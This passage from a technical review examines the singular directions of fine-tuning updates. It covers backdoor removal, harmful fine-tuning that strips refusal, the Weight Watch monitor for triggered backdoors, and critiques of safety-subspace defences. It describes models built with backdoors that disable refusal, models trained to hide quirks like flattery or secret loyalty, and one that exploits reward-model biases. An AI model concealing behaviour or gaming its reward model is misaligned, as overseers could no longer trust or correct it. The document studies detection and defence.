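Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied rank-8 adapters with backdoors in several small and medium-sized models. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the backdoor worked on 60.4% of test prompts. Removing the adapter's top singular component in each matrix reduced this to 0%. However, deleting two of the adapter's eight channels (each a column of B and the matching row of A) at random also reduced it to 5.4%. In the refusal experiments, by contrast, random removal achieved little. A successful repair needs a control because a fragile behaviour can disappear after almost any large enough change.

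Fu and Gao's own method removes the output direction that responds most strongly to changes such as an added trigger. It eliminated the backdoor in six of seven model configurations, but in Spark-X2.6-4B the backdoor's success rate only fell from 17.5% to 16.2%. They link this failure to the backdoor being spread across all of the adapter's channels, which would fit the results for spread refusal updates.

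They then retrained the repaired Qwen model on five backdoor examples. After one epoch, the backdoor worked 100% of the time. With the same training, the original model, which had never had the backdoor, was at 0% after one epoch and 100% after two. The first repair had hidden the behaviour but left enough of the update for the model to relearn it faster. The same test on a model with repaired refusal would show whether removing the top two directions undoes the damage or only weakens it until it no longer affects behaviour.

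Removing a direction can also stop a behaviour that the direction does not reliably produce alone. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoored and harmless updates to the part of a model that connects its image encoder to its language model. Their singular values were nearly identical. Most of the backdoored update's top five read directions lay within 30 degrees of the harmless update's directions, but one was consistently more than 70 degrees away. Removing that direction stopped the backdoor from working. With only that direction kept, the backdoor worked only occasionally, so it depended on other directions that also served the ordinary task.

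The important direction also does not always have one of the largest singular values. Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The direction that most clearly separated prompts with and without the trigger ranked twelfth by singular value in one attention output matrix, so removing only the top two would have left it in place.

Removal can even damage refusal. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that the activation direction associated with a backdoor overlaps with directions that mediate refusal, so removing it from the weights makes the model less safe. The paper proposes protecting the refusal directions during the edit. When Fu and Gao applied the method to their rank-8 adapters, the backdoor still worked on 27.5% of prompts. They attribute this to the adapter having so few directions that the backdoor and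 the ordinary task share some of them.

### Freezing layers moves the damage

Lee and colleagues also asked whether protecting the layers where the damage occurs can prevent it. To find those layers, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original's, then ran the remaining fine-tuned layers. They repeated this for different layers.

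Replacing the stream with the original model's activations had no effect in the early layers, but from a certain depth onwards it made the model refuse again. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has layers 0 to 31, this began at layer 15 for all three seeds. The updates in the higher layers therefore could not suppress refusal when those layers received the original model's activations. This might suggest that protecting the lower layers protects refusal.

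When Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell to between 0.00 and 0.01. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15, but freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it to layer 27 or 28, and freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to layer 29 or 30. As more layers were frozen, the total norm of the update fell to as little as 55% of its value without freezing, but the average norm in each matrix that could still change rose to as much as 157%. Fine-tuning therefore produced the same loss of refusal through larger changes to fewer matrices.

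The other five models also stopped refusing, with refusal rates of 0.00 to 0.04, and their transitions moved to two to nine layers above the frozen part. Llama lost refusal equally with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, so the adapter isn't responsible. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* cites two earlier studies that also found freezing safety-related parameters does not preserve alignment.

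Freezing layers did help preserve refusal when there were few harmful examples. After training on five, Llama kept a refusal rate of 0.91 to 0.96 if its lower layers were frozen, compared with 0.00 to 0.05 if they weren't. The protection held at ten examples and was gone by 25. When only the last layer was trainable, 100 harmful examples reduced refusal to 0.13 or less in four models, but the two OLMo models kept rates of 0.66 to 0.96.

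These results limit what we can learn from a single update. Its leading directions may explain how one training run removed refusal, but a run with different constraints can remove refusal by changing other layers, whose matrices have their own singular directions.

### Putting one direction back into the activations

If a few directions in the weights remove refusal, restoring a single direction in the activations might bring it back. Lee and colleagues tested this at one layer, using a matrix D of the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' residual streams. Adding all of D to the fine-tuned model's stream restores the original activations at that layer. They compared this with adding only the part of D along its top left singular vector, u₁u₁ᵀD, and with adding the rest, D − u₁u₁ᵀD.

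The table shows the resulting refusal rates on 40 harmful prompts. Each model and training setting represents one run.

| Fine-tuned model | Layer | All of D | Top direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, seven matrices, five epochs | 18 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seven matrices, five epochs | 26 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention only, three epochs | 22 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
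| Llama-3.1-8B, attention only, three epochs | 26 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 17 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A single activation direction accounted for nearly all of the recovery in OLMo-2-13B but little or none of it in Llama-3.1-8B. In the attention-only Llama run, removing two weight directions per matrix worked well, but neither the top activation direction nor everything else restored much refusal on its own, so the recovery needed both parts together.

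The two results are compatible because the weight repair changes two directions in each of 128 matrices. Each has its own write direction, and their effects combine and change as they pass through later layers. So a low effective rank in every matrix doesn't imply that the model's activations changed along one direction.

Lee and colleagues also tried adding the original model's refusal direction to the residual stream. The best version raised Llama's refusal rate to only 0.37, compared with an original rate of 0.92. The harmful updates wrote only 2.1 to 2.5 times as strongly along this direction as along a random one. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, this direction therefore accounts for far less than 1% of the update's energy, so the updates write mostly along other directions.

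## What do the singular vectors of an update point to?

The SVD determines singular directions by a geometric rule, without using the training data or the model's behaviour. Removing two of these directions per matrix can bring refusal back, but that does not establish that either one is "the refusal change", or that its read vector v and write vector u are the two halves of a mechanism. Finding out what a direction does requires further evidence, usually from text that the model processes.

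### One update, many factorizations

A LoRA adapter stores its update as a product BA (leaving out the constant α/r), and only the product affects the model. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A),

so an adapter that stores BM and M⁻¹A behaves identically. At rank 16, M has 256 entries, and almost any choice of them works. A single column of B and its matching row of A therefore don't describe a distinct part of the update.

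This causes trouble when researchers interpret the stored matrices directly. *GPart* (2026), which proposes an alternative to LoRA, criticizes methods that score activations against the columns of B, because the scores depend on how the optimizer happened to split the scale between B and A. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) warns that cosines between the raw factors of two adapters can mislead, and compares subspaces instead. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases for the column spaces of two B matrices, the similarity is

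‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / r,

using the Frobenius norm. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages r/d for random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, which is about 0.004 for r = 16 and d = 4,096.

The SVD gives one factorization of ΔW by requiring the read directions to be at right angles to each other, and the write directions to be as well. *W2T* (2026), a method for learning from adapters' weights, uses the SVD as the standard form because it depends only on ΔW. The signs of the directions remain arbitrary, as do the directions themselves when singular values are equal.

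However, a unique set of directions may not be meaningful. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) uses a training method that favours particular components and scores the relevance of each. In adapters for two language-understanding tasks, adding components in order of relevance captured the update's energy much faster than adding them in random order. This shows that training can single out a basis, but the test did not measure whether each component has a distinct function.

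The problem almost disappears at rank 1, because M is then a single number and a and b are fixed except for their scale and a shared sign.

### Two detectors that look like one direction

Suppose an update contains two equally strong components. One reads along a₁ and responds to requests about weapons, and the other reads along a₂ and responds to requests about fraud. Both push the model towards refusing, so their write directions b₁ and b₂ are similar, with a cosine of 0.8. All four vectors have length one, and a₁ and a₂ are at right angles. The update is

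ΔW = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ.

Its squared singular values are 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The first direction holds 90% of the energy, and the stable rank is 2/1.8 = 1.11. The singular vectors are

- v₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and u₁ = (b₁ + b₂)/√3.6
- v₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2 and u₂ = (b₁ − b₂)/√0.4

The first singular direction reads the sum of the two detectors and the second reads their difference, so neither matches either component. The leading write vector u₁ is only 18 degrees from both b₁ and b₂, but the leading read vector v₁ is 45 degrees from both a₁ and a₂.

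If we truncate this update to rank 1, weapons requests and fraud requests both produce the output ½(b₁ + b₂). This is close to what each produced before truncation, so the model would probably still refuse, and the smallest sufficient rank would be 1. A researcher who found that one direction held 90% of the energy and was enough for refusal might conclude that fine-tuning had created one general harm detector, when it had created two narrow ones.

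The stable rank can stay close to 1 with more components, for the same reason. If sixteen detectors have write directions with pairwise cosines of 0.8, the squared singular values sum to 16 and the largest is 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13, so the stable rank is 16/13, or about 1.23. Refusals resemble one another much more than harmful requests do, so overlapping write directions seem likely in a refusal update.

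The SVD would recover the two original components exactly if their write directions were also at right angles and one component were stronger than the other. If the write directions keep their cosine of 0.8 but the weapons component is twice as strong as the other, v₁ is about 23 degrees from a₁. Making one component stronger brings the first singular direction closer to that component's direction, but the overlap still mixes in some of the other.

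We can't tell from the matrix alone which case applies, because infinitely many pairs of components give the same ΔW. Looking at which prompts activate the detectors can help. If requests about weapons rarely involve fraud, the weapons and fraud detectors will usually be active on different prompts.

### Monitoring the write directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use singular vectors in Weight Watch, a method for spotting behaviour that fine-tuning has added to a model. As the model runs, Weight Watch computes the cosine between each token's activation vector and each of the top 20 write directions of every attention output and MLP down update. It records the lowest and highest cosines for each direction in ordinary conversations, then flags a new conversation if any token's cosine falls outside the recorded range.

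Zhong and Raghunathan also derive a limit on false alarms. Among n ordinary conversations, the newest has a 1/n chance of giving the lowest value along a direction and the same chance of giving the highest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the limit is 4%. The measured rates in the backdoor tests were below 1%.

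Weight Watch was tested on models with backdoors that switch refusal off. The table gives the share of triggered conversations it had flagged by the time the model finished replying.

| Trigger | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or string | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Several words together | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Any one of several words | 66.7% | 93.3% | not tested |

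Two further LoRA models, with short phrases as triggers, also reached 100%. Zhong and Raghunathan summarize the results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 66.7%. They attribute that model's low rate to its trigger words, which are common in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. When they repeated the training with unusual words, the share flagged before the reply began rose from 27.3% to 52.5%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 69.7%. Common words therefore explain at most part of the low rate, although the repeated run is hard to interpret because its model was somewhat incoherent.

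The directions provide information that the size of the change does not. In the five models trained with reinforcement learning, Weight Watch flagged 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts before the reply began. A method that measured only how far the activations had moved from the base model's flagged 11.5% to 97.4%. These updates start from the pre-trained Llama 2, so they include ordinary refusal training as well as the backdoor, and both move the activations. Projecting the activations onto separate directions can distinguish the two changes.

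The twelfth-ranked direction mentioned earlier comes from the layer 4 attention output matrix of one of these five models. Zhong and Raghunathan compared 313 harmful prompts with harmless prompts of similar structure, and this direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It therefore points to the trigger rather than to harm or refusal, even though the trigger's purpose is to switch refusal off.

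A trigger is probably an unusually easy thing to find in an update. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if training repeatedly uses a single fixed input v, each step changes the matrix by some vector times vᵀ, and the total change is

ΔW = g vᵀ,

where g is the sum of those vectors. This update has rank 1, and its read direction is the input itself. A trigger that recurs in the same form comes fairly close to this case, while harmful requests vary much more.

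Results were mixed for broader behaviours. In models trained to forget a topic, Weight Watch flagged 91.0% of conversations about Harry Potter but only 36.2% of those about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In a model trained to break down when it produces harmful content, it flagged 95.4%. So we can't assume that singular directions capture a broad change, though they sometimes do.

### What labels on the directions leave out

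Zhong and Raghunathan obtained labels for directions in ordinary chat models, and few of these labels mention refusal. Each label summarizes, in at most ten words, ten of the conversations with the highest or lowest cosines along a direction.

The directions with refusal labels are not always near the top of their matrices. The paper gives three randomly chosen refusal labels for each model, and the nine directions rank 1st, 2nd, 6th, 7th, 7th, 12th, 12th, 17th and 18th by singular value. Nine is a small sample, but the ranks are spread over the top 20 about as evenly as we would expect if refusal labels were unrelated to rank. Several of the directions are also quite narrow. One Llama direction goes with refusals of explicit sexual content, and one OLMo direction goes with refusal phrases cut off in the middle of "don't" or "doesn't".

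A label can also omit the range of subjects in the sampled conversations. For the second direction of one of Llama's attention output matrices, the most extreme conversation at the low end was about Chinese political doctrine. Only one of the other nine sampled conversations was on the same subject, and the rest included programming help, Japanese translation and a question about the First World War. Someone who looked only at the top example would call this a political direction, but the ten-word label mentions only words and fragments where the text breaks off.

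The number of directions with a given label does not measure how much training went into a behaviour. OLMo's training data is public, and Zhong and Raghunathan sampled 3,000 examples each from the supervised and preference data. Refusals made up 1.13% and 0.47% of these samples, respectively, and 1.6% of the directions had a refusal label. Politics made up 3.74% and 1.74%, but no direction had a political label.

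### Keeping only the first direction

A more direct way to test a singular direction is to keep only that direction of the update and see what the model does. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that have hidden quirks. The way these models were built makes them a useful test of whether the SVD can separate two trained changes, although the results do not concern refusal of harmful requests.

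The models come from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models for practising the detection of hidden behaviour. Each has one of 14 quirks, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues first trained a rank-64 adapter to install the quirk. They then froze it, trained a second adapter to stop the model from admitting the quirk, and added the two updates together:

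ΔW = ΔW_quirk + ΔW_concealment.

Half of the models learned their quirk from synthetic documents that describe it, and the other half from chat transcripts that demonstrate it.

Naphade and colleagues noticed that most matrices in an adapter they examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They guessed that the first singular direction held the model's quirk and the weaker ones held its concealment of the quirk. To test this, they reduced every matrix's update to rank 1 and asked the resulting model 15 questions about unusual habits. They gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses about the quirk, and counted the trial as a success if any guess was right.

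The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents and 18% to 38% for those trained on transcripts. One success was a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. With the full update, the only fault it reported was hedging too much. With the rank-1 update, it reported that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

This result fits the proposed explanation, but Naphade and colleagues call it unverified and say there is no strong theoretical reason for training to put separate behaviours in separate singular directions. The two-detector example gives a reason for doubt, because the first singular direction of a sum generally mixes its parts unless one is much stronger or the two barely overlap. If the quirk update is larger than the concealment update, truncation would mostly keep the quirk. Keeping only the second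 direction would be a good check, since it should preserve concealment without the quirk if their explanation is right.

The gap between models trained on documents and models trained on transcripts may have little to do with singular vectors. Before concealment training, the document models admitted their quirk in 59% of replies and the transcript models in only 10.5%, so the transcript models would be unlikely to admit it even if the concealment were removed perfectly. But Naphade and colleagues also found higher stable ranks in the transcript models, which could explain the gap instead.

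The high success rate is not strong evidence about the weights either, because hidden quirks in these models seem fairly easy to expose in several ways. Sheshadri and colleagues reached 83% to 87% on the document-trained models by having them continue a wide variety of texts, without using the weights and with a different investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. Naphade and colleagues also developed a method that amplifies differences between two models' next-token predictions, and it worked as well as truncation.

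Truncation worked worse on a model with many trained behaviours. Naphade and colleagues applied it to a model that had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of a reward model (the system that scores answers during training), such as a preference for numbers with a decimal point. With ten guesses allowed, the investigator identified none of the biases at rank 1, three at rank 2 and three at rank 3. The adapter's stable ranks were much higher than those of the AuditBench models, as we would expect if many behaviours occupy different directions. The experiment was brief and covered only one model, and Naphade and colleagues describe it as preliminary.

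### Reading a rank-1 adapter token by token

Training at rank 1 from the start avoids having to choose directions. Recording a component's a · x over a large body of text shows which tokens activate it. For comparing components, σ(v · x) is more useful, because a · x depends on how the scale happens to be divided between a and b.

Ward and colleagues ran a model with their rank-1 reasoning adapter on its training data and collected the 64 passages in which each of the adapter's 448 components was most active. A language model then described what each component's passages had in common and graded how specific the description was. One component responded to the word "Wait" and nearby punctuation, another to single-letter variables and exponents, and another to the numbers that mark positions in a molecule's name.

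Most components were harder to describe. The grader rated only 22% as clearly responding to one thing, roughly the same rate as for ordinary neurons in the original model's MLP blocks. It gave that rating to 62% of the features that the sparse autoencoder extracted from all 448 numbers together. An autoencoder can use information about which components tend to be active at the same time, which no single component provides. Even an adapter with one read direction per matrix may therefore divide a recognizable feature among several matrices, or combine several features in one.

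These readings show when a component is active, but not what it causes. Ward and colleagues tested this by switching off components and measuring the change in the model's next-token predictions. Components in layers 44 to 46 and in layer 62 mattered most, and those on gate matrices had the largest average effect. Switching off all the MLP components made the model do worse on one of three reasoning benchmarks than it had before fine-tuning, but with all the attention components off, it still did better than the original.

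The inconclusive steering attempts mentioned earlier had a noticeable effect only above 50 times a component's normal activity, and the model then tended to keep writing "Wait" and going back over its work. Effects at that strength may be a poor guide to what the component does at its usual strength.

A component can have a nonzero response to a token without having detected anything. *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?* (2026) found that a token's responses to the components of a trained adapter consist of a few large values and many small ones that look like Gaussian noise, with the same width as the noise in an untrained adapter. A method that ignores the small responses used an average of 8.6 of 32 components per token and scored 2.2 to 3.2 points higher than ordinary LoRA. A component's average activity can therefore be misleading, and it is safer to look at its large responses.

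An adapter of higher rank can still behave almost like a rank-1 adapter on a given set of inputs. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined adapters for tasks in which a model generalizes from its training data to something the data never states. It recorded the vectors that an adapter in one layer added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. In all but one of the tasks, nearly all pairs of these vectors had cosines close to 1 or −1. A rank-1 adapter's outputs always lie along a single line, so this result is informative only for adapters of higher rank. Forty tokens are also too few to rule out other directions that rarely matter.

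### Do the directions match known ones?

Researchers also interpret singular vectors by comparing them with directions whose meaning they already know. So far, these comparisons have not identified a refusal vector among an update's singular vectors. Paul found cosines near zero between probe directions and singular vectors. Lee and colleagues found that the harmful updates they measured write mostly along directions other than the refusal direction.

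Low cosines are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activation changes caused by adapters for Gemma-2-9B and compared the resulting features with 16,384 known features of the original model. The cosine between each new feature and its best match averaged about 0.071. Prasanth K says this is slightly above the roughly zero expected for random vectors and takes it as evidence that the adapters create distinct features.

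The expected cosine is zero for one random pair, but in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the best match for a random vector among 16,384 others would have a cosine of about 0.067. The measured value is close to what we would get if the two sets of features were unrelated, or if the autoencoders had not found stable features. The adapters were also trained on the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, so we can't learn anything specific about refusal from the comparison.

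### The missing test on refusal adapters

Nobody seems to have published a token-by-token analysis of a rank-1 refusal adapter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained suitable adapters but only conjecture a link to the refusal direction. The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues' small models, in which the leading read directions responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones.

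Xue and Mirzasoleiman's smallest successful adapter would be easy to examine because its 16 components produce only 16 numbers per token. If the components detect harm, their values should differ between harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording, such as those in XSTest. Some components might also respond to violence and others to fraud.

But the components might respond to the start of the model's reasoning rather than to harm, and push towards refusal by the same amount whatever the request. They could have learned this because every training example was harmful and every reply began with the same thought about not answering. They would then be just as active on a harmless question as on a harmful one, and the model's existing ability to recognize harm would determine which requests it refused, as it probably does after the hand-written ROSI edit.

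## Are the main directions of an update specific to refusal?

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* provides the main evidence that the leading directions of an alignment update are not specific to safety. It tested five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion parameters, and concludes that the directions that matter for safety also matter for ordinary learning, so filtering out one means losing the other. Several defences rely on the opposite assumption, that the leading directions form a "safety subspace" that affects nothing else. If that were true, a developer could split any later fine-tuning update into a part that preserves refusal and a part that damages it, then discard the damaging part.

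### One projection, step by step

Both sides of this dispute use the same operation. For one weight matrix, let V be the aligned model's weights minus the base model's.

1. Take the SVD of V and make its top k write directions the columns of a matrix U.
2. Form the projector P = UUᵀ, which keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest.
3. Multiply the later fine-tuning update by the projector to get PΔW.
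4. Add PΔW to the aligned weights in place of ΔW.

Using (I − P)ΔW in the last step removes the subspace instead of keeping it.

Suppose that ΔW = 3e₁aᵀ + 4e₂bᵀ, where the write directions e₁ and e₂ are at right angles, the read directions a and b are too, and all four have length one. If the subspace contains e₁ and is at right angles to e₂, then PΔW = 3e₁aᵀ. The update's energy falls from 25 to 9 and its norm from 5 to 3. The energy-kept ratio is

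‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖² = 9/25 = 0.36.

If the model refuses again after this, it may be because the discarded part 4e₂bᵀ was suppressing refusal, or because the remaining update is too small to suppress it. A norm-matched control separates these explanations by scaling the whole update to the norm of the projected one, giving 0.6ΔW = 1.8e₁aᵀ + 2.4e₂bᵀ, which keeps both directions. A random-subspace control projects the update onto k random directions out of d, which keeps about k/d of its energy. A subspace that is specific to safety should do better than both controls.

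### Five defences

Three of the defences take their subspace from aligned-minus-base weights. *Safe LoRA* (2024) introduced the approach and projects a finished adapter onto this subspace in selected layers. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the projector P during training by adding a penalty on the size of (I − P)ΔW to the loss. *CSULoRA* shrinks rather than deletes the parts of a finished update that lie outside the subspace.

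The other two compute the subspace from activations. *LSSF* records each layer's outputs on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals and keeps the leading output directions. It doesn't filter the fine-tuning update at all. It fine-tunes a copy of the aligned model on 500 harmful examples, reverses the sign of that update to get a "safety vector", projects the vector onto the subspace and adds the result to the damaged model. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, propose SPECTRA, which also takes the leading output directions on harmful inputs. It then sets

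W′ = W + α r rᵀPW,

where r is the refusal direction of the original aligned model. For an input x, this adds α(r · PWx)r to the output. The edit has rank 1, like the hand-written ROSI edit, and writes along the refusal direction.

The table gives one of the best results for each method. The models, data and measures differ, so the rows aren't comparable.

| Method | Model and damage | Before | After |
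|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | not given here | harmfulness 1.06 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| AsFT | Llama-2-7B-Chat, news data with 0–20% harmful examples | 21.5% unsafe replies | 4.1% |
| LSSF | Llama-3.1-8B, topic classification | 4% refusal on AdvBench | 100% |
| CSULoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions with 5% unsafe examples | 60.6% of harmful prompts answered | 1.7% |
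| SPECTRA | Gemma-2-9B, finance data | 66% success for an optimized jailbreak | 1% |

These repairs mostly preserved performance on the trained task. Accuracy on the news task went from 83.3% to 83.8% with AsFT, and classification accuracy went from 0.63 to 0.64 with LSSF. CSULoRA lowered Llama's instruction-following score from 83.0 to 79.2, losing about 40% of the gain from fine-tuning. On Gemma-3-4B, however, it cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 48.9% to 1.4% while the instruction-following score rose from 84.4 to 85.8.

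The defences work on these tests, but it is unclear whether they work because the subspace is specific to safety. None of the five papers reports a norm-matched control or a comparison with a random subspace of the same size.

### What the formulas do to an update

*Safe LoRA* doesn't cut V down to its top directions. Its exact projector is

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

and if V is square and has full rank, this is the identity matrix. The adapters in its experiments change only the query and value matrices, which are square in Llama-2-7B, and the difference between two fully trained checkpoints normally has full rank. The projection should then leave the update exactly as it was. The exact version nevertheless gave a low harmfulness score of 1.18 after training on purely harmful data. Perhaps the differences lacked full rank in practice, or rounding errors distorted the inverse.

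Safe LoRA also has a faster version, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which gave the score of 1.06. It rescales what it keeps, so it isn't a projector. It multiplies the part of the update along each write direction of V by ‖V‖ times that direction's share of V's energy. If ‖V‖ is 5 and a direction holds 1% of the energy, the factor is 0.05. When V spreads its energy over many directions, as alignment updates tend to, the formula can shrink nearly all of the update.

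Safe LoRA's choice of layers adds to this, because it replaces a matrix's update only if the cosine between the update and its projection is below a threshold. For a true projector, this cosine equals the fraction of the update's norm that remains after projection, which is 0.6 in the earlier example. With a threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA therefore replaces exactly the updates that would lose more than half their norm.

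AsFT uses the same formula for P, so it has the same ambiguity. If V is square and has full rank, I − P is zero and the penalty has no effect. If one instead uses Safe LoRA's faster version, and it shrinks most directions, then I − P is close to the identity and the penalty applies to nearly the whole update. The penalty would then resemble weight decay, a standard way of keeping weights small that uses no information about safety.

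In one relevant comparison, Yang and colleagues penalized the part of the update along the alignment direction instead of the part outside it, and the rate of unsafe replies stayed high at every penalty strength. However, if little of the update lies along the alignment direction, a penalty there would barely shrink the update, so the two penalties would differ in how much they shrink it as well as in where they act.

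Their other evidence is that the models stay safe under much larger changes along the alignment direction than along a harmful one, 13 times larger in Llama-2 and 67 times in Gemma-2. They call this a "narrow safety basin". But harmful fine-tuning selects for a direction that breaks refusal, so almost any other direction should look safe by comparison. They also report a cosine of about 0.0006 between the harmful and alignment directions, below the 0.0085 they found for random directions. Two random directions among 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would typically have a cosine of about 0.00024, so their random baseline is some 35 times higher than expected. We would expect two unrelated updates to have a cosine near zero.

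CSULoRA's formula is easier to interpret. It takes the directions that hold 95% of V's energy on the write side, does the same on the read side, and splits ΔW into four blocks according to whether each side lies inside or outside. It keeps the block that is inside on both sides and multiplies every other block by 1/(1 + λ), where

λ = (energy of the block) / (energy of the inside block + 0.05 × total energy).

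Suppose the inside block holds 10% of the energy, the two mixed blocks 20% each and the outside block 50%. The mixed blocks then shrink to 43% of their size and the outside block to 23%, which leaves the whole update with 45% of its original norm. If an update lay entirely outside, CSULoRA would only scale it down, to 1/21 (about 5%) of its size, and all its directions would stay the same.

### Do the top directions favour harmful updates?

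*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* fine-tuned two copies of each aligned model, one on 20,000 mathematics problems and the other on 4,000 harmful replies. It then kept only the part of each update inside the top k write directions of the alignment update, with k ranging from 1% to 99% of the full rank. One control instead used k singular directions picked at random from the same alignment update, and another used the directions of a random matrix.

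The energy-kept ratio rose in proportion to k for all three kinds of subspace, for both mathematics and harmful training, so neither update was concentrated in the alignment update's leading directions. For the same k, the random controls therefore keep about as much of the norm as the top directions do, so a difference in behaviour can't come from size alone.

The next table shows the results when k is half of the full rank. Accuracy is on grade-school mathematics after mathematics training. Harmfulness is GPT-4o mini's average rating, from 1 to 5, of replies to AdvBench after harmful training. Each pair lists the result for the top directions first, then the result for randomly picked singular directions. The last two columns divide the difference between the two numbers by the full effect of fine-tuning.

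| Model | Accuracy | Harmfulness | Accuracy gap | Harmfulness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.26 / 0.25 | 2.61 / 2.09 | 10% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 3.51 / 3.37 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.55 / 0.53 | 1.92 / 1.78 | 14% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.65 / 0.64 | 1.81 / 1.62 | 9% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.76 / 0.74 | 1.66 / 1.53 | 29% | 16% |

The top directions had more effect than random ones on both measures in every row. This is the paper's main point, and it is evidence against the idea that these directions carry harmful changes without affecting mathematics.

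The accuracy gaps are only one or two points, though, and the sampling error on a test of 1,319 problems is about one point. In the largest Qwen model, with k at a quarter of the full rank, random directions even scored slightly higher than the top ones (0.75 against 0.74). The harmfulness gaps are clearer, especially in Llama 2, and in four of the five models they are a larger share of the full effect than the accuracy gaps are. The paper says that the top directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally. Its results are better evidence that they amplify both than that they do so equally, and the effect on safety may be modestly larger.

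Because the alignment update also includes instruction tuning, the paper repeated the test with base models fine-tuned only on replies labelled safe. These models were not very safe. The Llama 2 version had a harmfulness score of 3.54, against 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat model, and harmful fine-tuning could raise it only to 3.84. A subspace from such weak safety training is a poor place to look for a refusal mechanism. The paper also safety-trained one model, Llama 3.2 1B, with DPO and found the same pattern.

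### Removing the subspace

A practical defence must handle updates that mix useful and harmful training. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* trained models on data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful replies, then removed the top alignment directions from the resulting update. Mathematics accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness by about the same amount. Removing directions from one layer at a time, in ten different layers of the smallest Qwen model, didn't reduce harmfulness while preserving accuracy either.

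The fall in harmfulness doesn't seem to come from lost capability or excess caution. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores changed by no more than about a point, and refusal of the harmless XSTest questions stayed between 3% and 6%.

The size of these differences is harder to determine because only the plots show the results of removing the subspace. The paper's tabulated values for the mixed data rise with k and are labeled in the captions as results of keeping the subspace.

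For random subspaces at half of the full rank, this doesn't matter, because keeping a random half is the same as removing a random half. In Llama 2, the mixed training raised mathematics accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. With a random half of the update, the scores were 0.25 and 2.15. So the model kept half of its gain in mathematics but less than a third of the increase in harmfulness, and the directions were chosen without any information about safety.

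A defence that produced these numbers would appear to have found a partly separate safety subspace. The effect doesn't occur in every model. In Llama 3.2 1B, the random half kept 38% of the gain in mathematics and 49% of the harm. But Safe LoRA and AsFT rely most on Llama 2.

### Comparing the subspaces directly

Even if the top alignment directions aren't specific to safety, some other set of directions might be. If so, we might expect alignment and harmful fine-tuning to change the same directions, since they push refusal in opposite ways. The paper tests this with mode subspace overlap. For each of two updates, it takes the fewest top write directions that hold a chosen share of the energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ have these k₁ and k₂ directions as columns, then

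MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

which extends the subspace similarity described earlier to subspaces of different sizes. It is 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces now average max(k₁, k₂)/d, so with 100 and 400 directions out of 4,096, chance is about 0.10. The baseline rises quickly as the energy share grows. An update that needs 2,000 directions has a chance overlap of at least 0.49, which leaves less room to detect anything.

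All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most, and the overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was not the largest in any layer. In the models trained only on safe replies, the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most.

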